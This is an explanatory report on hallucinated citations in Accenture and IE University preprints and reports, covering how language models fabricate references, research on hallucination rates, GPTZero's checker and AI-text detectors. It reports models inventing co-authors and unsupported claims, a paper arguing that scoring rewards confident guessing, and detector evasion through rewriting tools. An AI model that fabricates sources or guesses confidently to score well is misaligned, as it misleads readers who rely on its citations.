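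GPTZero flagged 16 of the 156 citations in the two Accenture preprints, or about 10 per cent. That is about 26 times arXiv's rate of 0.39 per cent, but the ratio greatly exaggerates the difference. Zhao and colleagues counted only titles that do not exist, so they would have counted none of the *ContextEcho* errors listed above. GPTZero also chose these preprints because of their errors, and the general rate had probably risen by the time they were posted. A fair comparison would apply GPTZero's definition to a random sample of arXiv papers from the same months.

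A mostly sound reference list with a few bad entries is the common pattern. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10 per cent of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. *ContextEcho*, with 7 per cent of its references flagged, resembles the first group, but *Authenticity Debt*, at nearly 17 per cent, is more unusual.

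### arXiv's penalty

arXiv's moderators screen submissions for basic quality but do not peer-review them or audit their references. They do reject many of the worst cases. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, Zhao and colleagues found a hallucination rate 4.5 times that of accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8 per cent of nonexistent citations get through. Journals do not catch many of the rest. When the team followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into print, 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated citations were still there.

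In 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references, according to Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library. The crackdown was under way by 17 May, when Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, mentioned it in a post that Tech Times UK reproduces. GPTZero says its own research prompted the ban.

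In papers like Accenture's, a citation to "John Doe and Jane Smith" would probably meet the requirement for clear signs of unchecked AI output, but a wrong surname or year might not, since people made such mistakes before chatbots existed. Coverage of the Accenture case mentions no arXiv penalty over either preprint.

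## How does a false reference come about?

A language model can produce invented references, altered references and unsupported claims. People and ordinary software can also produce all three, though they rarely invent a work.

### Writing a reference from memory

Developers train a language model by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. The trained model has no catalogue of publications and retains only tendencies from any one paper, such as which surnames are likely to appear near a certain title. When a user asks for a reference, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the authors, title, journal and year are complete, without comparing the result with a library record.

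For a famous paper, one continuation is much more likely than the others, so the reference is usually correct. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citations from language models, found that the references repeated most often across runs were to well-known papers. If the training text mentions a paper only once or twice, dozens of surnames may be about equally likely. The model still produces one, and the wording doesn't show how uncertain the choice was. One mistake also leads to others, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

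The table shows how this might go for a little-known paper on beekeeping. Both versions are made up for illustration.

| Field | Correct entry | What a model might write | Why it is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Tesfaye, Lindqvist and Moreau | Tesfaye, Bekele and Alemu | The first name is right, and the other two are common Ethiopian names that often appear near it. |
| Title | Listening to hives: sound sensors for highland beekeepers | Acoustic sensors for beehive monitoring in the Ethiopian highlands | It paraphrases the real title in words that are usual in such titles. |
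| Journal | Journal of Village Apiculture | Computers and Electronics in Agriculture | This real journal publishes many papers on farm sensors. |
| Year | 2019 | 2022 | Most papers on the subject are recent. |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | The paper's own number | A publisher's usual prefix and some plausible digits | The form is predictable, but the digits are not. |

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the same faults in references from four models. Each field looked right by itself, but the combination matched no publication. The example also shows that an altered reference can be hard to tell from an invented one, since the model started from a real paper but a reader who searched for the title would find nothing.

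Language models get the author list wrong more often than any other part of a reference. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine fairly small, freely downloadable models by having them write 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory. When asked for 15 references at once, no model got more than 14 per cent of the author lists right, while the best got about 40 per cent of the titles right. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that. Citation style made no measurable difference.

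Larger commercial models have the same weakness. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 55.4 per cent of the 24,518 responses, the cited work did not appear to exist. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3 per cent. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1 per cent of the time and the year 95.8 per cent, but the author list only 51.7 per cent. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented. A likely reason is that co-authors are harder to infer from a title than the journal is.

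Topaz and colleagues also tested whether models repeat false references already in print. Of the 69 removed references, 50 were fabrications the team had found in published papers. The models rarely reproduced them and usually generated different ones, which suggests that models newly invent most false references instead of learning them from training data.

Citations to recent publications are especially likely to be hallucinated. In *GhostCite*, the share of hallucinated citations rose from about 28 per cent for works dated 2000 to almost 99 per cent for works dated 2025. Recent works have had less time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some appear after a model's training data ends. Anyone writing about AI in 2025 would need many recent sources.

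A false reference often has several wrong details. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in NeurIPS conference papers, in which 66 were total fabrications and all 100 had more than one faulty field. However, the sample appears to be GPTZero's list, which leaves out common slips, so an entry with only one wrong digit was unlikely to be included.

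### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

In May 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, year and university, and none had the title or the year right. Kalai works at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a two-part explanation, with one part for each main stage of training.

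In the first stage of training, a model learns from a large body of text. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows a pattern. Other facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary because they can't be worked out from anything else in the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage, a model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts will be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. An obscure paper's co-authors are arbitrary in much the same way.

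The proof compares how often a model errs when it writes statements with how often it errs when it sorts true statements from plausible false ones, given a mixture that is half of each. Apart from some correction terms, which are usually small, the error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in sorting. A model that sorts 10 per cent of the statements wrongly would therefore write falsehoods at least about 20 per cent of the time. This result follows from fitting the model's probabilities to the frequencies in its training text, whether or not the model writes one token at a time, and it holds even if that text contains no errors.

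A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and developers use the second stage of training partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because of how the industry scores them. Most tests, including nine of the ten widely used ones the team examined, give credit only for a correct answer and treat "I don't know" the same as a wrong one. If a correct answer earns one point, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, whereas declining to answer earns none, so developers who tune a model for high scores are rewarding it for guessing.

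As a remedy, they propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same guess, with a 30 per cent chance of being right, would lose six points on average.

The first part of the argument is a mathematical result. The second is less certain, because the paper infers a cause from scoring rules without comparing models trained under different rules. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which decides for itself what to reward in training.

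Differences between models suggest that developers can reduce guessing. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference in 52.1 per cent of its responses and had the lowest overall rate of invented references, at 10.2 per cent. Among the requests it answered, the rate was 21.3 per cent.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess on factual questions from many fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to refusals to answer, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported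 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates cover only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, so its 11 per cent applies to the other 42 per cent, and it gave wrong answers to about 5 per cent of all the questions. All six models are newer than any that existed when Accenture and IE University published the agriculture report in November 2025. Guessing remains common in some leading models, but these rates don't measure how often a 2025 chatbot would have invented a reference.

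### What web search changes

A chatbot with web search sends queries to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input. The model can then copy a title and web address from that text instead of reconstructing them from memory. "Deep research" tools repeat this many times and write a long report with citations.

Search should make invented works rarer, but AI tools still cite some false web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the addresses that ten commercial models and tools cited. Depending on the tool, between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. Most of these probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages.

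The rate was 10.7 per cent for two deep research tools combined and 4.8 per cent for eight simpler search-connected models. Google's deep research tool accounts for the gap, with a rate of 13.3 per cent against 3.5 per cent for OpenAI's. It also supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research addresses. The ten models and tools date from 2024 and 2025, so they are a better guide to what an author could have used for the agriculture report than the Artificial Analysis figures are.

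Unsupported claims are a bigger problem than broken links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research tools. The team works for PwC, one of the firms whose reports GPTZero has investigated. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the cited pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model.

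Most of these models came out after the agriculture report, but GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were already available and scored 39 and 52 per cent. The percentages are approximate because another language model judged whether each page supported the claim, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its judgments.

More searching made the results worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (such as searches) from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The team attributes the drop to models mixing up which source said what when their input contains too much material.

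*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where such errors enter in three open-source deep research systems. These systems divide the work among several AI agents: some search, others write notes, and one assembles the report. The paper compares the process to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8 per cent of extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62 per cent of sentences in summaries of several pages and 71 per cent of sentences in the research notes. These mistakes include missing citations as well as unsupported statements. The sample covered only 20 research questions, and the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 76 per cent of the sentences they checked.

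Notes can lose a detail, such as the country where a study took place, but keep the link to the study. The agriculture report's cocoa claim fits this pattern, although a person working from hurried notes could make the same mistake.

Some tools do much better on some tasks. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) tested AI literature searches. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 found 44 papers for a physics project and made no errors in the references. This was a single project in a field with excellent free databases, and the model was again newer than the agriculture report.

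### Errors from people and ordinary software

Bad references also get into documents that people write entirely themselves. Many begin in a database. A publisher's record may give the year an article appeared online, while the printed issue has a later date. Software that reads scanned pages can garble a name. Google Scholar creates some of its records solely from other papers' bibliographies, so if a paper mistakenly cites a work that doesn't exist, Google Scholar can list that work and offer a ready-made reference to it.

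Reference managers, such as Zotero and EndNote, store these records and insert them into a document. When a user saves a web page, the program looks for the author and date in the page's code. If they're missing, the program may leave the fields blank or fill them with something else, such as the website's name or the date of its last update. Merging two records can combine details from both. A user who clicks on the wrong item in the list inserts an accurate reference to an irrelevant work.

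Some people make a new bibliography entry by copying an old one and typing over it. If they forget to change the author field, the new entry keeps the old names. *ContextEcho* lists the same authors for AgentBench as for the entry before it, which could be a copying mistake or a model's error.

Authors also copy references from other papers without opening the source, and so repeat any errors. Citations to a work that never existed can spread the same way. The publisher Elsevier used a made-up article called "The art of writing a scientific article" to show authors how to format a reference, and hundreds of published papers later cited it. A single mistyped character can also change a reference's year or make its DOI lead to a different article.

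A language model can also introduce errors into a reference list when people have written the report and found the sources themselves. If someone asks a chatbot to put the list into one style or fill in missing details, the model generates each entry again token by token. It may change a detail that was correct, and it supplies a likely one where a detail is missing. For this reason, Topaz and colleagues recommend taking the full record from a database instead of letting the model complete it. An author who used a chatbot only to format or complete the list could truthfully say that people wrote the whole text, even if the list contained hallucinations.

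### How often people made these errors before chatbots

Doubts about references are much older than language models. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine* until 1977, that cited sources may be "occasionally even imaginary".

The best early measurements concern unsupported claims, which *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) calls quotation errors. The pair's earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), is a cleaner baseline because it came out seven years before ChatGPT. It combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 per cent of quotations were wrong and that 11.9 per cent had major errors. The studies differed widely, but even the lowest rate was 6.7 per cent. Citing a secondary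 source instead of the original accounted for less than a sixth of the problems.

In the medical studies, about a quarter of the references people cited did not fully support the claims they were attached to. The best model tested by Onweller and colleagues had a similar failure rate, 23 per cent, and the worst commercial model failed on 61 per cent. The comparison is rough because the medical studies covered journal articles and used human judges.

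The 25.4 per cent figure measures quotation errors, which do not include misspelt names, wrong years or nonexistent works, so it is not a baseline for the errors that GPTZero flags. The human rate of citing nonexistent works was probably very low. Even in 2023, when some authors were already using chatbots, the *Lancet* study by Topaz's team found fabricated references in very few biomedical papers.

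The table shows which types of error each route can produce. "Rarely" means that the route would produce the error only through an unusual accident or deliberate invention. The entries are based on how each route works, not on measured frequencies.

| Error | Model writing from memory | Model with web search | Model formatting or completing a list | Database or reference manager | Person copying or typing |
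|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Correct first author, invented co-authors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Authors of a different work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reworded title | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Wrong year, volume or page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link or identifier that leads nowhere or to another work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
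| Real source that does not support the claim | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |

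## How are false references found, and how reliable is the checking?

GPTZero's software looks up each work that a document cites, and the company's staff check by hand any that the software can't match. The company says the software is more than 99 per cent accurate. Outside researchers got far worse results from it in 2026, although part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as an error.

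### From automated search to flagged citation

GPTZero finds suspicious consulting reports through an automated search, but its PwC investigation does not explain how the search picks them. The later steps are better documented. Shmatko and Esau, in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, describe them for the company:

1. The software extracts each citation from the document and splits it into parts, such as authors and title.
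2. It sets aside citations that nobody could look up, such as private letters and unpublished manuscripts.
3. It searches for the rest in GPTZero's own database, in outside bibliographic databases and on the web, and keeps the closest matches.
4. It compares up to six details with each match: title, authors, publisher or journal, date, web address and DOI.
5. Fixed rules place the citation in one of five classes: "exist", "exist with minor issues", "fake", "unsure" or "unknown".

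The comparison in step 4 is based on meaning as well as spelling. *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* match because they are the same book, even though one word differs. "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo" also differs from a real title by one word, but it does not match.

The rules class a citation as fake if either its authors or its title fail to match any source the software found. If both match but the year is wrong, the citation falls under "exist with minor issues". A citation can also be classed as fake if its authors match only loosely and its link or journal is wrong, or if it consists only of a broken web address.

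*ContextEcho*'s entry for AgentBench would count as fake under these rules because it names another paper's authors. The wrong years in the agriculture report, such as 2018 for a World Bank study from 2020, would count as minor issues and are probably not among the 15 flagged citations. Tech Times UK does list wrong dates among the errors in GPTZero's examples, but those entries may have had other faults.

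People make the final decision about flagged citations. According to Goldman, a member of GPTZero's machine-learning team checked every one in the NeurIPS papers, and GPTZero says it also manually checked those in the Accenture documents. The reviewers work for the company that sells the software, so their checks are not independent.

### What GPTZero counts as hallucinated

In its PwC investigation, GPTZero applies the term "vibe citation" to any reference that a generative AI tool probably produced. It lists three kinds of error that it considers common in AI output and rare in human writing:

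- mixing or rewording the titles, authors or links of one or more real sources
- making up an author, title, link, DOI, publisher or journal
- changing a real source's authors or title, for example by guessing a first name from an initial, adding or dropping an author, or shortening the title

The definition leaves out obvious spelling mistakes, dead links, missing links and other errors that a person could plausibly make.

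GPTZero distinguishes flawed references from hallucinated ones, using the example of "Deep learning", a 2015 paper in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. It classes a reference to "Deep leaning" by LeCun, Bengio and "Geoff Hinton" as flawed, but one to "Deep learning" by "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in "Science & Nature" as hallucinated, even though it plainly derives from the real paper. GPTZero's term "hallucinated" therefore covers many altered references as well as invented ones.

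Some entries combine an error that the definition excludes with one that it covers. Note 75 in the agriculture report misspells Sarah Hackfort's surname, which is excluded, but also gives her two co-authors she did not have, which is covered. The software's rules differ slightly from the definition because they count a bare broken link as fake. The definition excludes dead links, so a reviewer has to remove these cases by hand.

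### How accurate is the software?

A citation checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a sound reference, which is a false positive, or miss a bad one, which is a false negative.

GPTZero told Goldman that its software was more than 99 per cent accurate, but that figure does not separate the flawed citations the software misses from the sound ones it wrongly flags. According to the PwC investigation, the software catches 99 of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false positives, because it flags anything it can't verify online.

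In GPTZero's own tests, Shmatko and Esau ran the software on 98 difficult citations from the company's earlier investigations, which at least two people had labelled. It found 49 of the 52 fakes, or 94 per cent, and wrongly called two genuine citations fake. It also called two of 419 genuine citations from peer-reviewed papers fake, a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Peer-reviewed papers mostly cite works that databases cover well, so a consulting report that cites press releases, company web pages and charities' papers would probably produce more false positives.

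In *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), Li, Lin and Ma, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Ohio State University, tested GPTZero's checker, three general chatbots and two other citation checkers, including their own, CiteTracer. They took real references from computer science, altered one detail in some of them, such as the title, an author or the year, and gave the references to each tool.

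| Tool | Sound references wrongly flagged | Altered references caught |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 69 of 1,015 (7%) | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 of 1,015 (5%) | 1,019 of 1,132 (90%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 of 1,015 (2%) | 905 of 1,132 (80%) |
| GPTZero | 372 of 1,001 (37%) | 757 of 1,122 (67%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 of 1,015 (7%) | 654 of 1,132 (58%) |
| Hallucinator | 99 of 579 (17%) | 212 of 800 (27%) |

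These results are far below 99 per cent, but they don't directly test GPTZero's claim. Li and colleagues built a competing tool and designed the test around their own categories, under which a wrong year, journal or page number counts as a hallucination. About two-thirds of their altered references kept the correct authors and title, and GPTZero's rules would class most of those as real works with minor issues.

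The scoring seems to have counted any fault that GPTZero's software reported, including minor ones, which would help explain the 372 false positives. The software marked the year as wrong in about a third of the references whose year was right. Computer science papers often have one date as a preprint and another as a conference paper, so many of these errors may have occurred because the paper had two genuine dates.

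The difference in definitions does not excuse all of GPTZero's errors, because its own rules treat the title and authors as the most important details. When Li and colleagues altered the title, GPTZero's software identified the title as the problem only 51 per cent of the time. For altered authors, the rate was 34.5 per cent. In its reply, *What Counts as a Hallucinated Citation?*, GPTZero welcomes outside testing but disputes the result.

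GPTZero used software together with a hand check to flag the 15 citations, and neither side tested that combination. If the software had wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the agriculture report's 89 citations, it would have produced about 33 false positives, more than twice the 15 citations GPTZero published. Either the rate was much lower for this document or the reviewers threw out many of the flags. Li and colleagues advise checking flagged citations by hand before any editorial decision, because incomplete databases and misread PDFs can lead to wrong verdicts.

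### What a citation checker gets wrong

Works that are not online cause the most obvious false positives. GPTZero's software can class them as "unknown" instead of "fake", but only if the citation indicates that the source is unavailable. The two student projects that the agriculture report cites as unpublished should therefore not be classed as fake. A citation of an article from a small African journal that never put its issues online would look like any other, so the software could class it as fake.

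*Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, by Shmatko, Esau and Cui, compares GPTZero's checker with hand labelling by an expert on GPTZero's staff, using the 141 citations in a Deloitte report. Two of the citations carried the remark "copy on file with author", but the software treated them differently. It marked one as unsure and the other, a policy brief from a welfare charity, as not found. GPTZero then listed the brief among 20 "probable hallucinations", though failing to find a privately held document is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

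Paywalls are a smaller problem for this kind of check than moved pages, since publishers usually show an article's title and authors for free. Paywalls matter more when someone needs to read the article. When an organisation rebuilds its website, old links stop working, and a document with an unusual title may become hard to find even if it still exists.

Language can also produce a mismatch, for example when an author translates a foreign title into English or a database spells a name differently. Li and colleagues put variant and transliterated names in a separate class for a person to judge. The agriculture report covers Côte d'Ivoire and Mozambique, whose governments work in French and Portuguese, so a checker that searched only for English titles could miss genuine official documents.

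The software can also approve a bad reference. In the Deloitte comparison, it passed four citations that the expert had flagged. One garbled the title of a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney. The software found a match for the garbled title in an Australian government document that analysed Deloitte's faulty citations. Articles that reprint Accenture's flagged citations could mislead a checker in the same way.

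Unsupported claims, such as the one about cocoa, can pass the lookup because the reference itself may be accurate. GPTZero says its product can also check whether a source supports a claim, but the accuracy figures above measure only the lookup.

### Why an AI-text detector is different

Accenture could refute a mistaken flag on a citation by producing the cited work. An AI-text detector, by contrast, gives only a probability, which a reader can't check against a source. In the PwC investigation, GPTZero's detector gave an 84 per cent chance that one report was entirely AI-generated. Without the references and other end matter, the figure rose to 100 per cent.

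Independent evidence on AI-text detectors is more favourable than their reputation suggests, at least for text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, used 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, CVs and extracts from novels. Four language models each produced a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. The models were current in mid-2025, so the results are relevant to a report published that November.

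GPTZero's detector wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the human passages and missed between 0.2 and 3 per cent of the AI passages, depending on the model. A competitor, Pangram, had almost no false positives. At GPTZero's rate, a company that scanned 10,000 human-written documents would make about 70 false accusations.

GPTZero's detector did much worse after Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites text to sound human. It then missed about half or more of the passages in most categories. The detector also missed more AI text in passages under 50 words, and many references are shorter than that.

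The study did not cover documents that people and AI had written together, which may be the most common kind in an office. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), an article that links to a company selling a detector, summarises more recent research. In a February 2026 test of 192 texts, the detector Originality was right 69 per cent of the time and Turnitin 61 per cent. Both performed poorly on mixed writing and did worse on scientific texts than on humanities texts. An October review of 90 studies found that results varied considerably between detectors and that some wrongly flagged students' own work as AI-written.

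Editing can also change a document's AI score. Another October paper ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English-language editing, and some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores while others gave them lower ones. A report by four authors at two institutions, which an editor may have polished, is therefore hard for a detector to judge. Editing does not affect whether a cited article exists.

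### The check an editor could have run

Before publication, an editor could have checked whether each work cited in the agriculture report exists, whether its details are right, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The first two checks require no specialist knowledge.

The estimate below assumes that one careful person checks about 90 works, of which 75 are easy to find and 15 need a longer search. It also assumes 120 cited statements, because the report uses some notes more than once. The times per item are rough guesses.

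| Question | What the editor does | Assumed time | Hours | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Follow the link, search for the title, then try a library catalogue or ask the author for a copy | 2 minutes for each easy work, 20 for each hard one | 7.5 | Find most works and list the rest for a person |
| Do the details match? | Compare the authors, title, year, journal and link with the source itself | 2 minutes per work | 3 | Almost all of it, apart from unclear cases |
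| Does it support the sentence? | Find the relevant passage and compare the place, date, figures and strength of the claim | 10 minutes per statement | 20 | Suggest passages and likely mismatches |
| Total | | | 30.5 | |

This comes to about four working days. At five minutes per statement instead of ten, the total would fall to about 20 hours, and at 20 minutes it would rise to about 50. Some references take much longer than average. Shmatko and colleagues say their team argued for nearly an hour over a single citation in the Deloitte report. According to GPTZero's *'Hallucitations'*, some teachers say that checking citations doubles or triples their marking time.

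Software would save less of this time than its sellers imply. If a citation checker flagged 30 of the works and an editor spent ten minutes on each, the first two questions would take five hours instead of 10.5, and the whole job about 25 hours instead of 30. Reading the sources takes most of the time. A language model can help find the right passage, but a person still has to judge it, since the automatic judge that Hirsch and colleagues used often disagreed with human reviewers.

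A quicker partial check would have caught many of the worst problems. At one minute each, an editor could have compared all 120 statements with the titles of their sources in two hours. The editor could have noticed that a claim about sugarcane workers in Mozambique cited a thesis on mobile banking in Ghana, but would have missed the problem with the cocoa claim without also opening the article to see where the study took place.

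Publishers could shift much of the checking to authors by requiring them to submit a copy of each source with the supporting passage marked. Editors would then no longer need to search for missing works and could spend the time checking whether the passages support the report's claims. Authors who had read their sources would already have most of the material.

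## Do the errors show that AI was used?

At least one error in the agriculture report is hard to explain without a language model. But most of the errors a reader can confirm are the kinds of mistakes people made long before chatbots existed. GPTZero inferred a cause from the finished text. Accenture could examine its files and question its staff, but it has not explained what it checked.

### GPTZero's argument

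Sina cites a co-founder of GPTZero who thinks, based on the kind of error, that most of the mistakes look like AI hallucinations. People who compile a bibliography get a year wrong or misspell a name, but they seldom add extra authors to a real article or cite an article that no journal published, whereas language models often do both. The circumstances are also consistent with AI use. The report came out three years after ChatGPT, from a firm that considers AI use in promotions, and Accenture has not explained in detail how so many odd references got into one list.

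Figures from biomedicine support the inference that AI was used when a cited work does not exist. In the *Lancet* study, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose about sixfold from 2023 to 2025. If the causes of the 2023 cases had stayed equally common, they would explain only about 16 per cent of the 2025 cases. Chatbots are the obvious explanation for most of the rest. However, consulting reports may differ from medical papers, and the comparison does not cover wrong dates or misspelt names.

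The co-founder's statement is weaker than it sounds because GPTZero's definition excludes common human mistakes. Any list of flagged citations will therefore mostly contain errors that look like a model's, whoever made them. To show that the report's errors as a whole follow the AI pattern, GPTZero would also have to count ordinary slips, such as the wrong years in notes 5, 15, 43 and 56.

Papers with false references are not always AI-written, even by GPTZero's estimates. According to Goldman, the company thought that about half of the NeurIPS papers with flagged citations were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. The other half may have involved a model only for the references, or not at all. Tech Times UK reports that GPTZero also accepts that its tools do not definitively prove anyone used a language model.

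### The replies from Accenture and IE University

Accenture declined to explain how its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucination. Still, its access to the people and files involved gives it a large advantage over GPTZero. A false denial would also be risky, since two of the four authors work for IE University and could contradict it. And unsupported claims were common in published work long before chatbots.

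But how much "no evidence" tells us depends on how Accenture searched. The logs of its own AI tools would not show chatbot use through a personal or university account, and asking the authors would have meant relying on their memory of work done a year earlier. Accenture has not said which of these it did, or whether it saw IE University's files.

IE University did not name a cause and said that its authors were reviewing the sources and data. Accenture attributed the errors to people while its co-publisher was still checking them. The university's statement is compatible with either human error or AI use.

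### Two earlier warnings

On 17 May 2026, more than five months before the accusation, two researchers posted warnings about false references. Neither was commenting on Accenture.

Toby Murray, a computer security researcher, said reviewers for ACM CCS, a leading conference in the field, were suspecting minor bibliography errors of being hallucinations "when the cause is entirely unclear". He called it absurd to treat Google Scholar, and other tools that generate citations without a language model, as infallible.

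Casey Fiesler, who supported the crackdown on AI-generated papers, warned that language models do not "cite their sources". She added that asking one to generate, complete or fix LaTeX code can produce fabricated citations. LaTeX is a typesetting system that most computer scientists use, and its files store references as code. An author could ask a chatbot to fix a formatting error and get back a bibliography with different names.

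Murray's warning gives us reason to doubt GPTZero's inference about any minor error. An author's sincere denial may also be mistaken because, as Fiesler warns, a model can introduce a false reference without being asked. Her example fits *ContextEcho* better than the agriculture report, since consultants rarely use LaTeX.

### Which errors point to a language model

Wrong years and links that lead only to an organisation's home page are almost no evidence either way, since people, databases and models all produce them. Unsupported claims, such as the one about cocoa, are weak evidence for the same reason.

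Reworded titles are more suspicious. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* describes loosely paraphrased citations as a possible sign of careless AI search. But people also shorten titles or describe web pages in their own words, which may be how "Audio Watermarking Survey" got into *Authenticity Debt*.

Invented co-authors are much harder to explain as human error. Note 75 in Obado and colleagues' report gives Sarah Hackfort two co-authors, but anyone copying from the article's web page would have seen only her name. An author could have typed over an old entry and left two names behind, but neither name appears in the neighbouring entries. AI models often invent co-authors for real papers.

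Note 75 also shows that judging a reference by its appearance is risky. Its article number, 12345, looks like a placeholder but is correct.

A reference to a work that does not exist would be the strongest evidence of AI use. Notes 70 and 81 are the best to check because each gives a journal, volume, issue and page range, and a typing error would not produce all of those details. If the articles are missing from those issues, the likely explanations are that an AI model or a person made them up, or that an author copied a false reference from elsewhere. If the articles exist, neither note is evidence of AI use.

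Finding no invented works would not rule out AI use, though. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* points out that newer AI tools are not supposed to make up papers but still make smaller mistakes. As the tools improve, their errors look more like people's, so the type of error becomes weaker evidence of whether AI was used.

Another clue is that three of the report's links, to an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, a World Bank book and an Ethiopian newspaper article, end in "?utm". Tags that begin with these letters record where a website's visitors came from. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* says that one link in the PwC case contained the full tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which GPTZero cited as a sign of AI-assisted drafting.

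The tags in the agriculture report are cut off before the name of any source. The three websites are unrelated, so the tags may well have come from one tool that an author used to find all three pages. That tool could have been ChatGPT, but newsletters and social media posts also use such tags. Even a complete ChatGPT tag would show only how someone found a page, not who wrote the reference to it. The entry for the World Bank book has the correct title and authors.

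The uneven format of the reference list is evidence that a chatbot did not put the whole list into a single style. One entry gives a retrieval date, another has no author, and some name the same organisation as both author and publisher. A chatbot would probably have removed these differences. If a model did alter references, it more likely changed individual entries or was used before the authors combined their lists.

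### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. It starts from a prior, which is how probable the claim seemed before the evidence. The evidence then counts for more the likelier it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

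The claim is that someone used a language model on the report's reference list, and the evidence is that the list contains at least one real title with made-up co-authors. The figures below are all assumptions chosen to show the method, since nobody has measured them for consulting reports.

In a hypothetical set of 200 similar reports, authors used a model on the references in 100. If such an error appeared in 30 of those 100 reference lists and in three of the other 100, a report with the error would have a 30 in 33 chance, or about 91 per cent, of being one where a model was used on the references.

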